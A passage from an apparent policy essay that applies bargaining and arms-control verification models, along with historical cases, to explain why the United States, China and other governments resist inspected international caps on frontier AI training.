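Here x and y are what the first state would get each year from the better and the worse deal, out of a total benefit of 1. Each year without agreement costs the first state c₁ and the second c₂, and both discount future benefits at rate r. In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent, so the expected delay is one year. If r were 2 per cent, it would be five years. States that care more about the future hold out longer, because they expect to enjoy the better terms for longer.

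A limit on frontier AI that governments expected to last for decades could therefore provoke very hard bargaining. But fast progress in AI might make delay more harmful. If each state's annual loss from having no agreement rose from 5 to 20, the expected delay at a 10 per cent discount rate would fall from a year to three months. This assumes that the states can choose between only two deals. With more compromises available, they might settle faster, though Fearon notes that long stand-offs would remain possible.

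Fearon's main historical case is the arms race of the 1950s. In a memo of June 1955, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the risks of an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. Fearon thinks Dulles and President Eisenhower expected the Soviet Union to give way first and were waiting for better terms. An American official who believes, like Bessent, that China is many years behind in chips could reason the same way about AI.

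Fearon is also sceptical about the evidence from trade. Grieco and Michael Mastanduno showed governments bargaining hard for a larger share of the benefits, but Fearon found little sign that they feared military threats or economic extortion. Mastanduno himself wrote that the immediate concern was economic well-being. Grieco's European and Scandinavian cases look doubtful for the same reason, since it is hard to believe that Norway feared a stronger Sweden would attack it. By this standard, a government that rejects a training cap to protect the future income of its AI companies is pursuing an absolute gain, even if it cites China as the reason.

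### Enforcement after a shift in power

Uneven terms can also make cheating more likely. In Fearon's model, a state compares the benefits of obeying with what it could gain by cheating until the other side responds. Suppose a treaty produces a total benefit of 1 a year, undetected cheating is worth 20 a year, the collapse of the treaty would cost each state 1 a year, and both discount the future at 10 per cent. If they share the benefit equally, neither gains by cheating if the other can detect it and respond within about nine months. If one gets 0.8 and the other 0.2, the state with 0.8 has to respond within about seven months, because the other has less to lose. A leader that insists on very favourable terms may therefore give itself more reason to fear cheating.

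If states expect that they cannot enforce a treaty, they have little reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Fearon predicts that they will instead discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign vague agreements or not negotiate at all. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after Shenzhen fit this prediction. But the guardrails would look much the same if neither government wanted a limit.

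Enforcement in the model depends on retaliation. If one state cheats, the other stops cooperating too, and the prospect of losing the treaty's benefits deters both from cheating. This only works if the victim can still retaliate effectively. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes that two states are playing a different game once either can destroy the other. Fearon warns that even a less drastic shift in bargaining power may make retaliation ineffective later. If a state could gain a decisive military advantage from a few months of secret training, its victim would resume the race too late.

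Frontier AI probably meets Fearon's condition about promises. Trump and Xi could promise never to use superior AI to coerce each other, but neither could guarantee that his successors would keep the promise. It is harder to say whether the two governments could divide the gains so that neither lost bargaining power. A balanced deal may well exist, because they could vary the cap's level, its duration and any transfers. But to find it, they would have to predict how a cap would affect two AI industries with different chips and research methods, and an error of seven months would be as large as the whole American lead.

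Fearon allows that very cautious states might reject every possible division if they are uncertain enough about its effects. A better offer would not persuade such a government, though it would win over one that was holding out for better terms.

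## When inspection itself helps a rival

A government that fears cheating will ask to inspect its rival. The rival may refuse even if it intends to obey the limit, because inspectors learn more than whether it is obeying. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), inspectors in a data centre could gather detailed information about the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. A government that would admit neutral inspectors might still refuse its rival's, because they could take this information home.

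The fear that inspection will expose secrets to a rival is a relative-gains fear, because it would disappear if the rival did. It is easy to mistake for a sovereignty objection, since both lead a government to refuse inspectors. But a state worried about its secrets might accept an inspector who could see only whether it was obeying the limit, while a state guarding its sovereignty would dislike that inspector almost as much as any other.

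Monitoring that proves a state's compliance may also expose secrets that help its rival, a problem that *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls the transparency–security trade-off. CIA analysts recognised it as early as 1951, when they wrote that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to conceal weapons but would put more American secrets at risk.

Some officials also distinguished the fear that inspection would help a rival from the objection about sovereignty. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a top-secret American paper from 1963 on why Soviet leaders resisted inspection. Its main explanation was the leaders' fear that inspectors might find targets for an American attack. A secondary one was their "fundamental objection" to another source of authority on Soviet territory.

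The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, and Coe and Vaynman infer from this that it did not oppose inspections on principle. But Antarctica was not Soviet territory and held few Soviet military secrets, so we would not expect a refusal there whether the Soviet Union's usual objection was about sovereignty or about exposing secrets.

### The least monitoring that works and the most that is safe

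Coe and Vaynman ask why two states so seldom agree on the outcome of an arms race in advance, even though doing so would usually save them money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other inspect it.

Their basic model has a monitoring state, A, and a state that might arm, B. In each round, A either makes B a peaceful offer on the issue in dispute or takes a costly step, such as building up its own forces or attacking. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. It then decides whether to spend money on arming, which may fail. A may detect the attempt, and is more likely to if B has admitted monitors.

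Without a deal, B keeps monitors out and builds new weapons, because these would force A to offer it more. A may respond with an arms race or a war. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A gives it better terms in return but withdraws them if it catches B cheating.

Some invented numbers show how much monitoring this takes. Suppose a race would cost the two states 20 between them, so that a deal gives them 20 to share. A secret arms programme costs B 1 in each round and has a 10 per cent chance of success, which would leave B 120 better off than a race would. Ignoring any discount for the future, one attempt is worth

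0.1 × 120 − 1 = 11.

B loses its reward for complying if A detects the attempt. It also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A will then see the new weapons. If A's chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt is t, B's total chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9t. Even if A let B have the whole 20, B would comply only if

20 × (0.1 + 0.9t) ≥ 11,

which means that t must be at least 50 per cent. This is the minimum level of monitoring, and without it A cannot trust B. If A can reach the minimum by national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence), B need not admit anyone.

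The minimum amount of monitoring an agreement needs rises with the value of cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden weapons change the military balance more when none are allowed.

Monitoring also has a maximum, because it can weaken B in a conflict. Inspectors might find targets or recruit spies. If they learn enough, A will do better to break the deal and use the information than to keep its promises. In the example, B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is also worth 11, so A must leave B at least 11 of the 20 and can keep at most 9. If the inspectors' discoveries would be worth more than 9 to A in a conflict, no division of the 20 would keep both states in the deal.

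Suppose that inspections with a 60 per cent chance of catching B would also give A a military advantage of 5 at B's expense. The two states could make a deal. But if even a 50 per cent chance required inspections that gave A an advantage of 15, A would need more monitoring than B would accept. They would then race, although both knew that a deal would save them 20.

How much an inspection helps a rival depends heavily on what else the inspectors see along the way. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be more severe in closed societies and at military sites. A training run in a company's data centre should therefore be easier to inspect than the same run in a weapons laboratory.

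An agreement on frontier AI would require both states to open their facilities to inspection. The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other. In this version, no deal with inspections is possible if the trade-off is too severe for even one of them.

### When the temptation to cheat stops mattering

Coe and Vaynman prove that two states, A and B, can always make a deal if monitoring reveals only whether B is arming, however tempted B is to cheat. Even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly, with perfect monitoring A would know as soon as B began. A would then be no worse off than if B had started arming without a deal, and until then both would save the cost of an arms race.

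The proof depends on conditions that AI may not meet. If AI does meet them, a limit on frontier AI would be much easier to achieve, because governments could concentrate on building monitors that reveal only whether a rival is complying and would not have to reduce the benefits of winning.

One condition is that B makes only modest progress in each round, so that A can react in time. If a single round of secret work in the example had a 30 per cent chance of success, an attempt would be worth 35. A could withhold at most 20, so even certain detection would not deter B. Training runs that last for months meet this condition fairly well, since inspectors could discover one while it was still under way. The condition would fail if a new method let a small run produce a decisive system.

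Coe and Vaynman also assume that A can reward B for its restraint. The United States could offer China better access to advanced chips, for instance, but it tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Mutual restraint might be enough of a reward for two equal states, but a follower that expected to catch up would probably want more.

The reward has to come from what the states save by not racing, and those savings are harder to find in AI than in missiles. Missiles mostly cost money, but AI also earns it, and a cap on training would stop companies from building products that people want to buy. Unless governments put a high value on avoiding a loss of control, a cap might produce no net gain for the states to share.

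Coe and Vaynman mention a similar problem from the 1930s, when the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but would have lost the civilian use of cars and lorries. The model leaves out deals of this kind, including a training cap that applied to civilian companies.

This also assumes that both states know all the payoffs. Suppose A believes that successful cheating is worth 120 to B and accepts a 50 per cent chance of detection. If successful cheating is actually worth 200 to B, A would need a chance of about 94 per cent. Governments disagree about what frontier AI will be able to do, so mistakes of this size are quite possible.

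Beliefs about the danger matter as much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, describes a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will go ahead, with an equally bad result. A government that cared only about national survival would then build the system. If it put the chance of China going ahead at 5 per cent, it would hold back. Inspectors could not determine which estimate was right.

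### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing visits, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections to protect himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where Saddam lived and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

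Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, so the inspections never reassured them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. This claim goes rather far, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to invade. The case also departs from their model because Washington largely failed to see how much Saddam feared the inspectors, whereas A in the model knows exactly what B has to lose from inspection.

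### Warships and aircraft between the wars

The great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, neither of which required them to admit inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals could keep count through spies and newspapers. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but the British Admiralty thought any large excess would be discovered.

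Armies and air forces were harder to check. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. Allied inspectors in defeated Germany had shown that close supervision could work, and France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement.

Britain refused. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty considered the shortage tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. Ministers also worried that France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany, would discover how little the promise was worth. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

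The American fear fits the model well. Britain's worry about France fits it less well, because the danger was that a friendly state would lose confidence, but it shows that a state may refuse inspectors to hide a weakness. A state that is behind in AI might likewise want to hide how few of its advanced chips worked.

### Two pairs of Cold War negotiations

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own production plants either, and the talks failed.

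The two governments did sign a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to reconnaissance satellites. These let each side reliably count launchers but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited silos and submarines instead.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers another explanation. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. By the early 1970s, it kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched spacecraft on larger rockets from well-known sites. Analysts could then tell the two apart, whether or not their satellites had improved.

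Both explanations could be right, but neither is complete. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote to their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. The Soviet Union therefore also had reason to fear uneven effects, but it had caught up by the time of SALT I.

Talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles are stronger evidence for the trade-off, because negotiators were still arguing about inspections after settling most other terms. These missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed the right to inspect any missile-related facility at any time.

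Soviet officials believed that inspectors would study their other weapons. American officials came to realise that Soviet inspectors, given the same right to inspect, could learn about stealth technology and radar. People in Washington nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production plant. The plant made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that measured the second stage inside its closed canister. The scanner could identify a banned missile while revealing little about a permitted one.

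Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him. The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987, knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

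The scanner made inspection less of a security risk, but it was not the only reason resistance eased. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, and he stood to learn more about his own military from inspections. Much of the earlier resistance seems to have come from officers who wanted to avoid embarrassment, a motive that had little to do with sovereignty or American gains.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

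The scanner worked because a machine could measure a difference between the two missiles. Vaynman and Volpe examined whether such differences explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. They classified 24 technologies by two properties.

The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. The second property, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration means they will see more unrelated secrets when they do.

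Some technologies changed class over time, so the 24 produced 29 cases:

| Military use | Integration | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets from the 1970s and on early space weapons |
| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | Many agreements, checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
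| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last class a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970.

Nuclear technology avoided the dead zone because it has few uses. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich uranium for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give them less reason to attack.

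By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies, shipping companies and surveyors were coming to depend on satellites. Three attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal enough information to create an unacceptable risk.

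Vaynman and Volpe studied only five cases, and they knew how the negotiations had ended when they classified each technology. Bad relations between the superpowers could also explain the failures to agree on space weapons. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments had signed a missile treaty that June. The reply is persuasive for the 1970s, but it doesn't show that the governments would otherwise have agreed on space weapons.

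### Where frontier AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. They think military systems will look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and that AI will spread so widely that even a limited disclosure could expose other military or commercial systems. In their online appendix, they also rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, although they exclude both from the 24 because neither is a weapon in itself.

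A rule that permitted civilian uses of AI and banned military ones would probably be close to impossible to check in everyday use. The same model can draft a contract, plan a supply convoy or look for a weakness in a foreign network. To find out which it was doing, an inspector might have to read its users' requests, and few companies or armies would allow that.

A cap on training computation applies regardless of a model's purpose, so inspectors would not need to know what the model is for. They would have to distinguish one large training run from several small ones, or from the ordinary use of finished models. This is also difficult, but it does not require inspectors to separate military from civilian purposes, the distinction on which Vaynman and Volpe base their forecast.

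Large training sites have some of the features that made nuclear plants possible to inspect. They are expensive and need enormous amounts of electricity and specialised equipment. *The Manhattan Trap* considers it unlikely that the United States could hide a superintelligence project from China, partly because China could monitor energy use, construction and supply chains. If companies kept their largest runs in a few buildings away from their other work, inspectors could visit those buildings without seeing much else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters and protecting trade secrets. It notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against verification of the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing such secrets.

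The comparison with nuclear plants also has limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states might hide or disperse data centres, and that finding one does not show how its owner uses it. Chips used to train a model one month may be used the next to answer customers' questions or run an intelligence agency's work, so an inspector checking a training run might also see user data and government work.

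An inspector could also steal something more valuable from a data centre than from a missile factory. A spy in the factory may learn how to build a missile, but his country still has to build it, whereas a spy in the data centre might copy the finished model, because a model is a set of numbers. An American lead of seven months could disappear as soon as the copy reached China. Even *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which explores many ways of checking compliance, acknowledges that it may be hard to give inspectors enough access to a model while limiting the security risks.

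A rival may be able to steal an AI model even without inspections. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that capable states might obtain a developer's most important data despite strict security. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the maximum transparency a state can accept depends only on what inspections add to the advantage a rival already has. A laboratory that foreign spies have thoroughly penetrated therefore has less to lose by admitting inspectors.

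Equal inspection rights might not make the leader and the follower equally secure, because they would probably want to protect different things. The leader has better models and training methods, so it has more to fear from copying. The follower has less worth copying, but it might fear that inspectors would expose its shortage of chips or find weak points that its rival could later attack.

On balance, large training sites, like nuclear technology, seem hard to distinguish but still separable from most other activity. That may change, as it did for space technology. Space technology was easy to limit in 1967, when the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but it had entered the dead zone a few years later. If developers learn to spread large training runs across ordinary commercial data centres, AI training could enter it too, and a cap that inspectors could check now might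 become impossible to check safely.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of capabilities. A state can often observe an attack on its networks without seeing inside the attacker's systems, so such rules avoid much of the trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe admit that states could respond to a violation only after it had done damage. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would defeat the purpose of a limit meant to stop anyone from building a system people could not control.

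## How to tell which objection a government really has

A government may refuse foreign inspectors because it dislikes outside authority, fears for its secrets or plans to cheat, and the refusal looks much the same in each case. One way to tell these motives apart is to imagine changing one feature of the situation at a time and ask whether the government would still refuse.

### Four changes to the same proposal

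Suppose a treaty would cap training runs at 10^26 operations and send inspectors into data centres, and a government turns it down.

The first test, the same one that defined the two motives, is to imagine that no other state can ever build frontier AI, though other states still want the treaty. Fear of the rival would then disappear, but an objection to outside control would remain.

In the next case, the rival is back and accepts the same inspections, with as many visits and as much access. This satisfies a government that minded being singled out and, if the inspections work, reassures one that feared secret violations. It does nothing for a government that thinks the cap itself favours the rival, or one that wants to keep the rival's inspectors away from its secrets.

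If the inspectors were replaced with perfect monitoring that revealed only whether a site was breaking the cap, then cheating, spying and the presence of foreigners on the premises would no longer be concerns. But other governments would still have a say over the rule, and the cap might still favour the rival.

Finally, a hypothetical agreement could keep the inspectors but guarantee that neither state gains on the other, whether through cheating, stolen secrets or the cap's ordinary effects. A government could sign this agreement if its only objection was the fear of falling behind, but not if it objected to the inspectors themselves.

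The table shows what a government with a single reason for refusing would do after each change.

| Reason for refusing | No rival | Rival accepts identical inspection | Perfect monitoring, nothing else revealed | Inspectors stay, neither side gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders would have authority over its AI policy | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Foreign inspectors would enter its facilities | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
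| The rival might cheat | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The cap would favour the rival | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Inspectors would take secrets to the rival | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| It doubts the danger | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The guarantee is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because it freezes the existing gap between rivals. A follower that wants to catch up and a leader that wants to extend its lead would both reject it. Either refusal could be mistaken for an objection to inspectors. But both governments would change their minds if the rival disappeared, so their real concern is relative position.

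A government that doubts the danger gives the same answers as one that rejects outside authority, so we have to tell them apart by what they do at home. If a government caps its own companies' training runs but rejects the same cap in a treaty, it evidently believes in the danger. We learn much less from the absence of a domestic cap, because a government that feared its rival would also hesitate to restrain its companies alone.

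No government will face these exact choices, but some of what governments say and do comes close. For example, a government may reject international authority on subjects where its rival hardly matters, or object to domestic rules that involve no foreigners.

### The United States

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Washington also argued that countries should keep control of their own AI policies (Digital Watch, *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject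 to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

These objections don't depend on China, since Kratsios could have made them even if the United States were the only country able to build frontier AI. The administration's attitude to other subjects supports this reading. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical commentary, notes that Trump rejects the whole idea of global governance and has called it a form of "coercion and dominance". A president with that general view would probably refuse an international AI agency even if he had no rival to worry about.

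But Kratsios also had American leadership in mind. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* takes two messages from his Security Council speech, that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States would lead the world in AI permanently. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that he wanted American AI to set the standard for the world and offered partner countries help with "sovereign AI ecosystems" running on American infrastructure. The partners would then depend on American suppliers, which would limit their sovereignty. The offer suggests that the administration wants other countries to have AI of their own only on terms that preserve the American lead.

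Trump himself talks more about China. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins" and that he opposes stronger regulation because it could let China overtake the United States. In September 2026 he wrote, "We are leading China, and all others."

Trump applies this argument to American regulation as well as to treaties. Domestic laws carry no sovereignty cost, so he must object to them for another reason. If he means what he says, he objects because they would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on, and he would not object if China were not a competitor.

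David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, gave a narrower reason in the same month. He said that China had already rejected slowing down, and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise to do so. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, and he warned against handing "the whole ball game to China". This is the fear of cheating, which perfect monitoring would remove completely if it were possible.

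If Sacks's reason were decisive, we would expect the administration to welcome work on verification. Days after he spoke, a group of governments proposed exploring an international institution that could help with it, and the United States did not join them. This suggests that solving the problem he described would not be enough if the solution involved an international agency. Sacks may still have been sincere, since the administration might want better monitoring but prefer to develop it alone or with China.

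The administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that it agreed to a standing dialogue, in which Bessent expects the two governments to exchange practices for testing models. The administration evidently accepts contact with China but not an international agency. However, an exchange of practices lets each government choose what to reveal and leaves both free to act as they like, so neither gives up much advantage or sovereignty by agreeing to it.

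The American record therefore contains both objections, and each seems genuine. The United States would probably reject an international agency with authority over its companies whatever China did. It seems less certain to reject a cap agreed only with China and enforced by each country's own regulators. Fear of losing the lead looks like the larger obstacle to that kind of cap.

### China

The Chinese government speaks in favor of global governance. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. In September Xi urged the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, to speed up work on a global framework for AI. Taken at face value, this record suggests that the government has little objection to international institutions.

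But an institution that China founded is unlikely to interfere much with China. Some observers quoted by the Associated Press saw it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Beijing could support such a body and still refuse to let foreigners inspect a data centre in Hangzhou. None of the talks announced so far has involved inspections, so Chinese officials have had little occasion to say whether they would accept them.

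They have said more about unequal treatment. In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown that would require China's cooperation and urged the United States to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Under Amodei's plan, China would slow its AI development and remain short of chips, so its objection is easy to understand as a fear of uneven effects. But Beijing would have complained about the chip restrictions even if he had never mentioned a slowdown.

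Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said that before serious talks, the United States would have to show that safety rules applied just as effectively to its own companies. Identical rules ought to satisfy a government that resents being singled out, but the account also wanted the United States to go first. If the rules slowed American companies before China had promised anything, they would also help China catch up.

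McGuire makes the fullest case that Beijing mainly worries about its relative position in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the Beijing summit in May 2026. He argues that the risk of falling further behind the United States drives Chinese policy far more than the risk that terrorists or other groups will misuse a dangerous model. He estimates that China is about eight months behind and concludes that its leaders, who believe they can catch up, will not accept any limit that stops them from trying.

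McGuire draws part of his evidence from the only official dialogue on AI safety that the United States and China held under President Biden, in 2024. The American government sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about American controls on chip exports. McGuire infers that Beijing saw the talks as a way to get the technology it needed.

He also points to China's long reluctance to accept arms control with the United States. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to see a limit on AI in the same way. He also thinks China has had no experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into signing their first agreements within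 nine months.

The military writings are good evidence for a fear of uneven effects, because they describe almost exactly that. The 2024 meeting is weaker evidence. A government desperate to catch up would complain about chip controls, but so would one that wanted to help its companies sell more, or one that was willing to discuss safety but wanted concessions in return. Beijing may have sent diplomats instead of experts because it did not take the danger very seriously. McGuire is also describing a rival's motives from the American side.

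On his account, China would refuse a cap even with identical inspections or perfect monitoring, and would also refuse a guarantee that kept it eight months behind. A government that rejected outside authority on principle would refuse all of these too. Their responses would differ only if the United States ceased to be a rival.

McGuire's recommendation, though, implies a prediction that could be checked. He wants Washington to close the loopholes in its export controls and widen its lead to 18 or 24 months, while limiting any dialogue to safety. He thinks tighter controls would hurt China badly, because he estimates that it will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He argues that once Chinese leaders saw they were losing ground quickly, they would welcome even modest limits on American AI. They would also be more likely to comply, for fear that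 superior American models would detect cheating.

If he is right about the motive, China's willingness to accept a limit should change with the size of the gap. An objection to foreign authority should be the same whether China is eight months or two years behind, because an inspector is equally foreign in both cases.

The direction of the change is harder to predict. A freeze that left China two years behind would be worse for China than a freeze today, so a wider gap would make a limit attractive only if Chinese leaders expected the gap to keep growing without one. A narrower gap might also make a limit attractive, since the Soviet Union signed SALT I only after it had caught up in missiles. McGuire considers letting China catch up but rejects the idea because the United States would then have to trust China not to use its new capabilities against it.

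Beijing might also be wary of inspectors because it fears for its own hold on power. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that people with ulterior motives could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, and singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Saddam Hussein resisted inspectors out of a similar fear for his regime. Such a fear is partly about the United States, but a government worried about its own citizens would still have it if the United States fell far behind in AI.

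McGuire's reading is more plausible than one based on sovereignty alone, because Chinese statements about AI so often concern chips, containment and unequal rules. But there is no Chinese response to a real proposal for inspections, so it would be rash to assume that Beijing would accept them on balanced terms.

### The Call for Control

Most governments have no frontier AI industry, and some of them have asked for more international oversight. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal that Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

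The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess its risks. They ask governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

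Singapore, the EU and the other nations calling for control did not ask for a limit on development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that their text stops short of calling for a slowdown. If an institution convened governments when a model crossed a threshold, they might agree on a limit, but they would be free to do nothing.

The signatories were mostly asking for oversight of other countries' companies, so their signatures don't show that they care less about sovereignty than the United States does. Mandatory testing of the most advanced models would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers, and a shared institution would give a country such as Estonia more influence over frontier AI than it could have alone. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards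 need international cooperation. An international body could give Singapore more control over its own future.

The signatories did show some concern about relative position, since they wanted stronger oversight without a wider gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. India, which did not sign at the launch, had made a related point at the Security Council a year earlier. Its statement, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025), called for standards that would address the risks, promote innovation and make the benefits of AI accessible to all. A country with this concern might support inspections of frontier laboratories but oppose a cap that left the existing leaders with the best models.

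The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were also missing at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The United States' absence matches its earlier rejections of global governance. China's absence is harder to explain, given its support for global governance elsewhere. It may have objected to the proposed institution, preferred the one it had founded in July, or seen no advantage in joining an initiative led by two members of NATO.

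One missing signature can prove little, as events in November showed. Seven weeks after the Call for Control, which France had not signed, France hosted an online meeting and led a new declaration there. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Call for Control among the efforts it built on. Britain and Japan also took part in the meeting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and planned to put AI high on the agenda of the G20 in 2027. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, a mild defence of national discretion.

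Reports differ on who endorsed the Paris text. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada and five other countries, but not Japan, while Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first supporters. BetaKit adds that the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The declaration is voluntary, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, so signing would have required very little of the two governments. Perhaps they feared it would lead to binding rules, or just saw no point in it.

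### Doubt about the danger and the interests of companies

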